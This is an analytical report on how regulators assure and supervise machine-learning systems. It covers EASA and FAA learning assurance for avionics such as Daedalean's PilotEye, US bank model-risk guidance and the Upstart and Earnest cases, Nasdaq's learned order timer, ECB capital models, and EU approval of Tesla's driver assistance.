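Suppose a program must warn the pilot if another aircraft will pass within 500 metres in the next 30 seconds. Engineers split this requirement into smaller ones, such as calculating the closing speed, and write code for each. They record which requirement each piece of code serves and which test checks it. Then they measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. If the tests never ran a line, either a test is missing or the line does something that no requirement calls for.

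A neural network is a model made of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Engineers can write an overall requirement for a network that finds aircraft in camera images, but they cannot break it into smaller requirements that explain the weights. The FAA acknowledges in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that the links between requirements and implementation "are broken" in such a system. Engineers also normally list the ways each component can fail, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's odd behaviour in advance.

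Coverage tests also stop being useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every image passes through all of a network's units, so a single test can produce 100% coverage.

### EASA's learning assurance process

EASA worked out its alternative with Daedalean, a Zurich company that makes camera systems for aircraft, in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021. EASA called the first report a major step towards defining learning assurance. The second report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), set out the steps. Its authors came from both organizations, so the regulator developed its method with a company that hoped to be among the first to use it.

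Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, making a W. A camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft shows how the steps work.

The maker first defines the operating conditions, for example daylight, visibility above five kilometres and a range of altitudes. It also sets performance requirements, such as how far away the system must detect a glider. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on EASA's latest guidance, explains that the agency treats these declared conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. The maker cannot show which rule produced an output, so it shows that the system was working in conditions it was built and tested for.

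The operating conditions determine what data the maker needs. If the system will fly over snow, the maker needs images of white gliders against snow that people have labeled correctly. The maker keeps separate sets of images for training, for choosing between models and for the final test. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said the company was flying a plane and a helicopter across Europe and the United States to collect images over different terrain, from deserts to mountains.

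Before training, the team decides how it will measure performance, which designs it will try and how it will choose between them. It then trains several versions and selects one.

Next, the team runs the selected model on the test images. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same images can undermine the result. EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new images. Such mathematical limits are often too loose to be useful for large networks, so in practice the maker depends heavily on broad and difficult tests. The safety assessment must then account for the model's errors.

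The trained model has to be converted for the computer on the aircraft, which is usually much less powerful than the ones used for training. Engineers may, for instance, round the weights to fewer digits, which can change some outputs. The maker must show that the converted model has not lost accuracy, runs fast enough and fits in the available memory.

Independent reviewers then re-examine the data and the training. They might find that some test images came from the same flights as the training images, which would make the test too easy.

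In flight, a monitor can check whether the camera images still resemble the training data. Cima and colleagues consider this essential, because test results provide little evidence of how the system will perform on different kinds of images. The monitor can also make mistakes, so the maker needs evidence that it will detect unfamiliar images without constantly switching the system off.

This process gives an authority much more to examine than a single accuracy figure, but it does not let the authority trace each requirement to code, as it can with conventional software. A maker could follow every step and still miss a rare combination of light, background and aircraft type.

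For the first applications, EASA therefore accepts only models trained in advance on labelled examples, and it excludes functions at Levels A and B.

### The FAA's approach

EASA wrote general objectives first and is applying them to products. The FAA is first agreeing on criteria with individual applicants and plans to generalize from them later. It records these criteria in an issue paper, which sets out how the maker of a novel product can show that the product complies with the existing rules. The FAA expects those rules to suit locked models, because the rules require any system, whatever its technology, to perform its intended function and keep the risk from failures acceptable.

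The agency wants companies to start with functions whose failure would matter little. One early example is a neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is rated Level D and replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power. In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a Collins engineer says that the aim was to test the certification path and that the company worked with the FAA for more than a year. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper on how Collins could show compliance. That approval covers the method and does not certify the product.

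The two agencies also differ somewhat over evidence. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a common standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. One draft drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The first edition would go no higher than Level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worried that the draft concentrated on how makers develop a model rather than on how the finished model performs. The FAA wants makers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

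The FAA has a point, since careful development doesn't guarantee a good model. But measurements of a model are only as good as the test data, and judging that data means examining how the maker collected it. The authorities will therefore need evidence of both how a model was developed and how it performs in tests.

Neither agency expected to move quickly. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, reports that EASA's roadmap anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA's gives no dates for adoption. In 2024 the FAA thought agreed methods for highly critical locked models might be possible in three to five years. It also planned to issue a draft policy statement by the end of 2024 and its first position papers on particular uses in early 2026. Its page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on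 28 September 2026, though it would not show finished policies.

Working case by case can be slow. Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* that a bill before Congress in August 2026 would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. The bill mainly covers new types of aircraft, such as electric air taxis.

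### The Avidyne and Daedalean traffic detector

PilotEye, the leading test case, is a camera system for small planes that Daedalean developed with the US avionics maker Avidyne. It looks for gliders, birds, drones and other objects that may not broadcast their position, and warns the pilot, who decides what to do. The companies are seeking approval at Level C.

Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an already certified aircraft design, and EASA was to validate the approval at the same time (Future Transport News, *Behind the Scenes*). In April 2022 the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued its equivalent, a certification review item, according to Daedalean's *Robust & Safe*. These documents dealt with how to show compliance and did not approve the product. At the time, Daedalean expected a certificate in 2023. It also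 planned to raise its landing system to Level B in 2024 so that the system could control an aircraft in an emergency, although EASA's first guidance excludes that level.

The 2023 date passed without a certificate. In June 2025, AIN's sponsored article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* reported that the system had completed two of four audits and gave the end of 2025 as the new date. In October 2025, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported that the third audit had begun that summer and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. The first two audits normally cover planning and development, and the third covers verification, so the authorities were only starting to audit the main test evidence three and a half years after the application.

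In January 2026 the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean (Destinus, 2026), in a deal valued at 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus's chief executive promised to continue Daedalean's civil work and to use its technology in interceptors, cruise missiles and drones, according to ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026).

No certificate for PilotEye had been publicly announced by early December 2026. The company would have good reason to publicize one, so the system is probably still uncertified five years after the application.

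Dubois reported in an undated article, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, that another product, a system that warns pilots when they are likely to run off the end of a runway, might be approved first, followed by traffic detection, both within 12 months. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected EASA's first approvals by the end of 2025. There is no public sign that EASA has certified the runway system either.

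Whether aircraft already use machine learning depends partly on how the term is defined. The FAA reports that the newest standards for collision avoidance systems, known as ACAS X, use risk models developed through machine learning. ACAS X works from a table of scores that its developers calculated in advance from a model of how aircraft encounter each other. Engineers can inspect such a table much more easily than the weights of a neural network that interprets images, so ACAS X does not show how to certify that kind of network.

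### What flight hours can prove

The helicopter version of Daedalean's detector has flown more than 1,200 test hours. If it had no failures, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about one per 400 hours. A typical target for major failures is one per 100,000 flight hours, though the FAA accepts a higher rate for the lightest aircraft. Showing that the detector meets the typical target would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 30 years for ten aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year.

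Completing 1,200 hours without a failure would also be weak evidence that a detector meets the target. One that failed ten times as often as the target allows would still have an 89% chance of doing so.

Authorities don't require a measured failure rate for ordinary software, which couldn't meet that requirement either. They instead accept evidence about how the maker developed and checked the software. This evidence is easier to trust for ordinary software because authorities have decades of experience with aircraft built this way, which they don't yet have with learning assurance.

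Testing encounters rather than hours can fill some of the gap, since an hour in an empty sky barely tests a traffic detector. Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its detection software, according to Evans. If a maker kept that many encounters for testing and its detector caught every aircraft, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about one in 5,700 encounters. If once every 20 flight hours (an invented figure) a pilot meets an aircraft that no other system reports, the limit would be about one miss in 113,000 hours, which is within the target. This result would hold only if the test encounters were as varied and difficult as real ones.

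The system around the network can also make up for some of its errors. If errors were independent, a network that misses an aircraft in 10% of images would miss it in five images in a row only once in 100,000 times. But consecutive images show the same aircraft against the same background, so whatever hid it in the first image may well hide it in the fifth. A maker therefore has to measure how often the errors coincide instead of just multiplying the percentages.

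The other evidence comes from simulation, deliberately difficult tests, monitoring in service and limits on what the system may do. PilotEye only advises the pilot, who still has to look outside. This is a strong reason to accept more uncertainty than in a system that steers the aircraft, provided that pilots do not look outside less because they trust the detector.

### Retraining is a design change

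The FAA is focusing on locked models, which it calls "learned" AI, and treats models that keep learning in flight as a research problem. Daedalean's networks are locked, and the company tests each software update before a mechanic installs it on the ground.

A maker may retrain a locked model on data collected in service, but the FAA requires safety assurance for every new version. The FAA and EASA both divide design changes into minor ones, which a maker can often approve under a procedure the authority has accepted, and major ones, which need closer review. A maker would probably find it hard to classify a retrained detector as a minor change, since retraining can alter which aircraft it misses. Under EASA's guidance, a maker that changes the computer on the aircraft or the development environment must also analyze which checks to repeat.

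Aviation therefore has the same problem that led to predetermined change control plans for medical devices, but no general equivalent of those plans. The FAA recognizes that the need to check each version limits how often makers can update, and wants methods proportionate to the change. An engineer from the air taxi company Joby Aviation, quoted by Evans, called safe updating "the next big question" and hopes that makers will be able to update models periodically without full recertification. A similar plan could work in aviation if the authority fixed the tests in advance and withheld some of the test data from the maker.

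A locked detector can still drift, for example as new kinds of drone appear. The FAA would handle this through its existing programme for safety in service. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) advises authorities to ask applicants how they will detect drift and falling performance after deployment.

### EASA's latest proposals

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published the first proposal in November 2025, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses as of September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory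 proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025)).

On 3 June 2026 the agency also released a draft of its third concept paper, which is guidance rather than law. The draft adds models that learn by trial and error, systems that reason from stored knowledge, and operations where a person may be far away or absent (EASA, 2026). According to mefby's essay, it also covers large language models but limits how critical their tasks may be. General AI that can do any task "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

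Machine learning has spread more easily in tasks where an error does not directly endanger a flight. Companies use it to sort safety data and estimate risks, and are exploring its use in predicting when parts will need maintenance. These tools can still affect safety. Under EASA's approach, a tool may not need approval if someone independently and fully checks its output, but if engineers rely on unchecked output in safety-related work, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The FDA makes a similar distinction for software that advises doctors. Both approaches are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

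### Was the caution worth it?

Caution seems right for systems that control the aircraft, because nobody has a proven way to show that a large neural network will fail rarely enough, and one accident could kill hundreds. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, concludes that safety-critical uses still need significant advances in assurance and certification.

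The case is weaker for PilotEye. Without it, the pilot of a small plane often has to spot by eye any glider that does not broadcast its position. A detector that missed one glider in five could still prevent collisions, as long as pilots kept looking out and false alarms were rare. Delay therefore makes flying less safe, but nobody can estimate by how much from public information, because Daedalean has not published the necessary detection rates, false alarm rates and studies of pilots' behaviour.

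It is unclear how much of the delay was the regulators' fault. The applicants had to produce kinds of evidence that no company had produced before, and Daedalean's early dates look very optimistic. Gouverneur told Scerri that uncertified military markets were "excellent proving grounds" for the company's products. Slow certification may have pushed Daedalean further towards that work, though the buyer's interest in military drones could explain the sale just as well.

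The industry does not seem to want a radically different system. AIA, the US aerospace trade association, asks regulators to start with lower-risk uses and write new rules only where there are real gaps, which is close to what the FAA says it is already doing. EASA's draft may do more to keep caution from delaying systems that would prevent accidents. Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system could cause by failing, without giving credit for the accidents it prevents. According to mefby, EASA now proposes that an AI system shown to make flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. A product like PilotEye might benefit, but its makers would first have to show how many collisions it is likely to prevent.

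## Checking the models that banks, lenders and exchanges use

Aviation authorities want to see evidence before a model is used in flight, but a US bank can generally start using a credit model without showing it to any regulator. Examiners come later and mostly judge the quality of the bank's own checks on the model.

A large bank can have hundreds of models that score borrowers, flag suspected fraud and forecast losses, and no agency has the staff to approve each one. The bank loses its own money if a model leads it to lend to people who don't repay, so it has some reason to check whether the model works. It has less reason to check for errors that hurt other people, such as turning down borrowers who would have repaid.

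### What the bank has to check

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Their current advice on models is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. Suppose a bank builds a machine learning model that estimates how likely a personal loan applicant is to default within a year.

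The bank starts by adding the model to its inventory, a list of all the models it uses or is developing. A good inventory also helps the bank see risks that several models share. For example, if five models depend on the same unemployment forecast, a bad forecast can make all five inaccurate.

The developers then document what the model is for, which data they used and why they chose the method. They test it on loans that were not in the training data, preferably from a later period. But the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so a model can look accurate on those borrowers and still be wrong about the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse.

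People who did not build the model should then validate it. The agencies call this work "effective challenge". In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that it depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". For example, a validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the product, and no influence if the developers can ignore them.

Validators check whether the model's design makes sense and compare its predictions with what happened. The agencies accept that, for some models, measuring which inputs matter or comparing the model with another may be more practical than checking the underlying theory. This helps with machine learning models, which may have little theory to check. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is finished if it limits or closely monitors that use.

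A bank that buys a model may never see the vendor's code or data, but the agencies consider it sound practice for the bank to validate the product and keep comparing its predictions with outcomes. Many hospitals installed Epic's first sepsis model without doing either.

After launch, the bank monitors the model and decides whether to adjust its output, retrain it or replace it if it gets worse. The bank also decides which changes are big enough to need fresh validation. An examiner can later ask for the version history and the validation reports. If the validators have approved every model without requiring any changes, the examiner has good reason to doubt that they are challenging the developers' work.

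### A drift check

Defaults take months to appear, so banks also watch for earlier signs of drift. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the scores of recent applicants with those of the people on whom the bank developed the model. The bank divides the scores into bands and calculates, for each band,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

It then adds up the results. In this invented example, the share of low-risk applicants falls from 50% to 40% and the share of high-risk applicants rises from 20% to 30%.

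| Score band | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Banks customarily treat a total below 0.1 as stable, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and treat anything higher as a major shift. The index here is about 0.06, so it would not trigger an alert. But suppose the bank lends to everyone, and 1% of low-risk borrowers default, 4% of medium-risk ones and 10% of high-risk ones. Its expected default rate would rise from 3.7% to 4.6%, or by about a quarter.

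Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten bands and only 100 recent applicants, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09, so a small lender would get many false alarms. SR 26-2 doesn't prescribe the index or the usual thresholds, which are rules of thumb.

The index also measures only changes in the mix of applicants' scores, not the accuracy of the model's predictions. If a recession doubled the default rate in every score band but the mix of scores stayed the same, the index would be zero. The bank would discover the problem only by comparing predictions with actual defaults.

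### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had written SR 11-7 together, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Any size, with effort matched to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | A wide range of quantitative methods | Only "complex" ones, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
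| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Status | Guidance, worded as supervisory expectations | Guidance, with no supervisory criticism for non-compliance |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Only a few dozen US banks have more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

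Examiners can still act against unsafe practices despite the promise of no criticism, but they would have to point to a particular practice or violation of law, and a missing validation report would no longer be enough by itself.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions by themselves) but still applies to other machine learning models. If a bank uses a large language model to read applicants' bank statements and passes the result to its credit model, SR 26-2 applies to the credit model but not the language model. A careful validator would still ask whether the credit model's inputs were reliable.

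The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request was still being planned in July, according to Charles River Associates' *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) did not list it by 2 December, and its *2026 News Releases* (2026) did not list it by 4 December. The request was meant to come from all three agencies, including the OCC, so it has probably not appeared.

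On 4 November the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI following an executive order. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to look at what a system could do if it failed rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework was written with the help of AI and sets no expectations for banks.

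### Was the change a good one?

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion in her speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She argued that supervisors had stretched the old guidance "in unintended ways" and that fast-moving technology may need a different approach. The Government Accountability Office had also found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. US agencies must send rules to Congress before they take effect, so the finding gave banks some grounds to complain that examiners were enforcing mere advice.

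Banks had asked for changes, but not necessarily for an exclusion. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House's science office that clarifying the 2011 guidance would make AI easier to adopt. It also called that guidance "an effective foundation" for managing model risk, including for AI.

The American Banker article criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many questions about AI, especially agentic AI, themselves. In September 2026, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

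Despite the exclusion, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six unnamed people who described growing efforts to contain AI risks.

But examiners may find it harder to make banks fix problems. Their usual tool is a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice that the bank must fix something. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule limiting when examiners may use these notices, to focus on the most significant risks. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap such limits because of the risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

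The lighter treatment of small banks and simple models seems sensible, because a yearly review of a minor spreadsheet wastes money. Excluding generative AI is harder to defend. It is still useful to state such a model's purpose, have independent people challenge it and compare its output with reality, and the OCC's November framework recommends much the same things. Bowman is right that some details need to change, since a language model can give different answers to the same question and its vendor may update it without warning. The agencies could have added advice on those details without removing the rest.

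Supervision also has a gap where a model harms customers but not the bank. Bowman said in the same speech that the Federal Reserve was giving priority to problems that lead to bank failures. A credit model that wrongly turns away some applicants is unlikely to cause a bank to fail. In April, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on legal compliance.

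### What examiners find stays confidential

Neither side in this debate can show how well SR 11-7 worked. Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026) explains that examination reports and letters to banks are secret. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many credit models examiners have criticized, what was wrong with them or whether the banks fixed them. There is no public list of bank models like the FDA's list of devices, so researchers cannot audit them as they have audited medical AI.

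The OCC (2026) argues that banks need confidentiality to be candid with examiners. In August 2026 it proposed letting banks share findings without permission in more situations, for example with affiliates or with US service providers that agree to keep them secret. This would help banks work with their vendors but would not give the public more information.

The Federal Reserve made a rare exception after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. The next month it published a review of its own supervision, along with many of the underlying documents. The bank had used a model without machine learning to estimate how rising interest rates would affect its income. When the model showed too much risk, the bank changed its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits, with little evidence, which made the risk appear smaller. Examiners told the bank that its simulations were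 unreliable in November 2022, four months before it failed. At the time of its failure, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

The examiners found the fault but didn't get the bank to fix it in time. Publishing their criticism earlier might have pressured the bank's managers, or it might have set off the run on deposits sooner. The risk of a run is a good reason to keep findings about a particular bank secret, at least for a while, but not to withhold totals, such as how many models examiners reviewed and how many had not been properly validated.

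### Upstart's no-action letters

Some decisions on particular models are public. Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model uses an applicant's education and job history as well as ordinary credit data. Both can be related to race, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans racial discrimination in lending. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. In it, the agency's staff said they did not intend to recommend action against the company under that law over its model. In return, Upstart agreed to test the model and report the results.

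The CFPB published some of these results in August 2019, in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower, so an average rate of 20%, for example, would fall to 16.8%. Approvals rose in every racial and ethnic group that Upstart tested, and the CFPB reported no disparities that called for further analysis under the company's compliance plan.

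These are substantial gains, but Upstart ran the comparison and built both models. The result also doesn't show whether the model is fair. If a lender approves 40% of one group and 20% of another, and both rates rise by 27%, the gap grows from 20 percentage points to about 25.

The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, soon raised this concern in *Educational Redlining* (2020). It requested quotes from Upstart for made-up borrowers who differed only in where they went to college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more on a five-year loan of $30,000 than a graduate of New York University. Upstart later agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its model. The public learned more about the model's fairness from this private review than from the CFPB. The firm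 found gaps in approval rates for Black applicants that were large enough to justify looking for a less discriminatory model. The review ended in 2024 in an impasse over whether such a model was good enough to adopt.

The CFPB issued Upstart a second no-action letter in November 2020. The letter covered the model as Upstart had described it in its application and a confidential compliance plan, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Upstart Network*. Upstart had to notify the agency before making significant changes.

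On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add a large number of new variables to its model. The CFPB wanted time to study them. According to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022), Upstart replied that credit markets were changing quickly and that it would probably need more urgent revisions. It asked the agency to backdate the letter's expiry to 30 May. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and did so on 8 June.

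The order also addressed the risk that the public would misread the letter, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). The worry was reasonable because a company can easily present a promise not to sue as an official endorsement.

Once the letter ended, Upstart still had to obey the lending law, but it could change its model immediately and the CFPB no longer had a right to advance notice. The agency's attempt to look more closely therefore left it with less information. The letter might have lasted if it had set tests that a new version could pass without further review, as a predetermined change control plan does for a medical device. The compliance plan was confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it included such tests.

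### Nasdaq's learned timer

Stock exchanges face a process much closer to premarket review. A US exchange generally has to file rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment. In December 2022 Nasdaq asked to let a machine learning model set a timer in one of its order types.

The order type is for patient investors, such as pension funds. It trades at the midpoint between the best prices to buy and sell, but only after a short wait. The wait protects investors from very fast traders who see a price about to move and trade before others can react. Nasdaq introduced the order with a half-second wait in 2018 and cut the wait to 10 milliseconds in 2020. A longer wait gives more protection but leaves some orders unfilled.

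Under the new rule, a model sets the wait for each stock and recalculates it every 30 seconds, using more than 140 pieces of market data. Nasdaq trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which choices score higher. The wait must normally stay between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds, but it rises to 12 milliseconds when trading in a stock becomes unusually unstable. The SEC approved the rule in September 2023. Nasdaq said that in its tests the new timer completed about 20% more orders and reduced unfavourable price moves after a trade by about 11%.

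The model makes 780 decisions a day for each stock over a trading day of six and a half hours. The SEC could not review them all, so the rule restricts what any version of the model can do, however Nasdaq trains it, instead of requiring a test of each version. Nasdaq can't go beyond the permitted range without another filing.

The range keeps the possible harm small, and investors who dislike the timer can use another order type. These safeguards help answer two reasonable concerns. One is that nobody outside Nasdaq can predict the wait for a particular order or check why the model chose it. The other is that Nasdaq could be tempted to favour speed over protection, because it earns fees when orders trade. Limiting the model to a range works because it produces a single number and people broadly understand what happens at each end.

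### Capital models at the European Central Bank

The main exception to self-approval in banking is the internal capital model. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The riskier the loans, the more capital the bank needs. Under EU law, a bank can use its own models to estimate the risk, but only with its supervisor's permission. For the largest banks in the euro area, that supervisor is the European Central Bank (ECB).

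Banks gain from models that underestimate risk, so they are not neutral judges of their own models and need permission to use them. A hypothetical bank with €1 billion of loans and an average risk weight of 50% needs capital of 8% of €500 million, or €40 million. If a new model lowers the risk weight to 35%, the bank needs only €28 million.

Approval doesn't guarantee that a model is sound. Between 2016 and 2021, in its *Targeted Review of Internal Models*, the ECB re-examined models that banks were already using, many of which national authorities had approved before the ECB took over supervision in 2014. It carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and ordered corrections. These raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, which are used to set how much capital they must hold, by about €275 billion, or 12%. The project report gives totals but not the findings for each bank, which shows that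 a supervisor can publish useful evidence without exposing individual banks.

The ECB added a section on machine learning to its *Guide to internal models* in July 2025. The ECB allows such models but expects banks to be able to explain them and to show that any extra complexity improves performance. A bank would therefore have trouble justifying a neural network that is barely more accurate than the simple formula it replaces.

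The EU has also set numerical thresholds for changes. Commission Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to credit risk models mainly by how far they reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets:

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| A fall of at least 1.5% for the bank's credit risk overall, or 15% for the loans the model covers | Get approval first |
| A smaller fall, but at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Notify the supervisor two months ahead |
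| Less than that | Report afterwards, usually once a year |

Some changes, such as certain changes to how the bank defines default, need approval or advance notice whatever their effect on capital. The numerical thresholds let small updates through quickly and leave less room for dispute than the FDA's test of whether a change "could significantly affect" safety. But they measure a change's effect on capital, not on the model's accuracy. A retrained model might overestimate the risk of some borrowers and underestimate that of others, leaving the bank's total capital requirement almost the same. The thresholds would not catch this, so the supervisor would have to rely on the other criteria and on the bank's own validation.

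### The Earnest settlement

Enforcement against lending models has lately come from US states. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral policy disadvantages a group such as Black borrowers without good reason. The same month, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, partly over disparate impact.

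According to the attorney general, one of Earnest's models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms. The company also automatically rejected applicants who had neither US citizenship nor a green card. It had not tested its models for disparate impact, and it had trained them partly on earlier decisions by its staff, whose biases a model could easily learn. It also gave some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for the decision.

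Earnest did not admit wrongdoing. Under the settlement it must test its models for unfair results, document how they work and report to the attorney general. A good validator would have asked for most of this before the first loan. Using a college's default rate penalizes a reliable borrower because other students at the same college defaulted. Comparing approval rates with and without that input would have shown whom it affected and how much accuracy it added.

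The published settlement describes the model's inputs and the missing tests, which is more than the public usually learns from a bank examination. It does not include the model itself or enough test results for outsiders to calculate how many people the model wrongly refused. SR 26-2 would not have applied to Earnest, because the company is not a bank.

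## Approving driver-assistance software in Europe

A European carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can use software that steers, whereas a US lender can start using a model before any regulator has seen it. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a Tesla system that did not fit the existing rules, and other EU countries have spent much of the year deciding whether to accept that approval.

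### The two UN regulations

Many of the EU's technical requirements for driving software come from regulations that countries negotiate at the United Nations. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself and the person behind the wheel may look away. The system must handle emergencies on its own. When the driver needs to take over, it must normally allow at least ten seconds for them to do so.

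The regulation sets requirements that an authority can test. If a slower car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is longer than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and then braking at 6 m/s². If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car 30 km/h, the limit is about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of just under nine metres.

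Germany's vehicle authority approved the first system under this regulation, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021. It let drivers take their eyes off the road at up to 60 km/h on mapped motorways. The system was easier to test because slow motorway traffic involves relatively few kinds of situation.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, in which the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. It requires makers to use visual, sound and touch warnings to discourage drivers from relying too much on the system. Makers must also report safety-critical incidents, and report on performance at least once a year, according to Electrek (2026).

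Tesla's FSD Supervised (short for Full Self-Driving) is a driver-assistance system, despite its name. It steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and country roads as well as motorways. Sensors check that the driver is watching the road and has hands free to take the wheel. According to RDW, the car warns an inattentive driver and eventually blocks the system for a time. The authority therefore has to assess the software together with an ordinary driver who is supposed to catch its mistakes, which is harder than testing whether the car brakes when another cuts in.

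### Article 39

Regulation 171 did not cover everything the Tesla system does. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that makers can already get approval for hands-off driving on motorways, but comparable systems on other roads require hands on the wheel. The Tesla system also departs from the rules by adapting to the speed of other traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. It needed some further exemptions because the rules are written for separate functions, while Tesla's end-to-end system works as a single unit.

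Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation allows exemptions for new technology. The maker must show that its product is at least as safe as one that meets the current requirements. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval valid in its own country, which other member states can choose to recognise. Ford used this route for BlueCruise, its hands-off system for motorways.

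An approval covers the whole EU only if the European Commission authorises it after member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. If the vote fails, the national approvals lapse after six months, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

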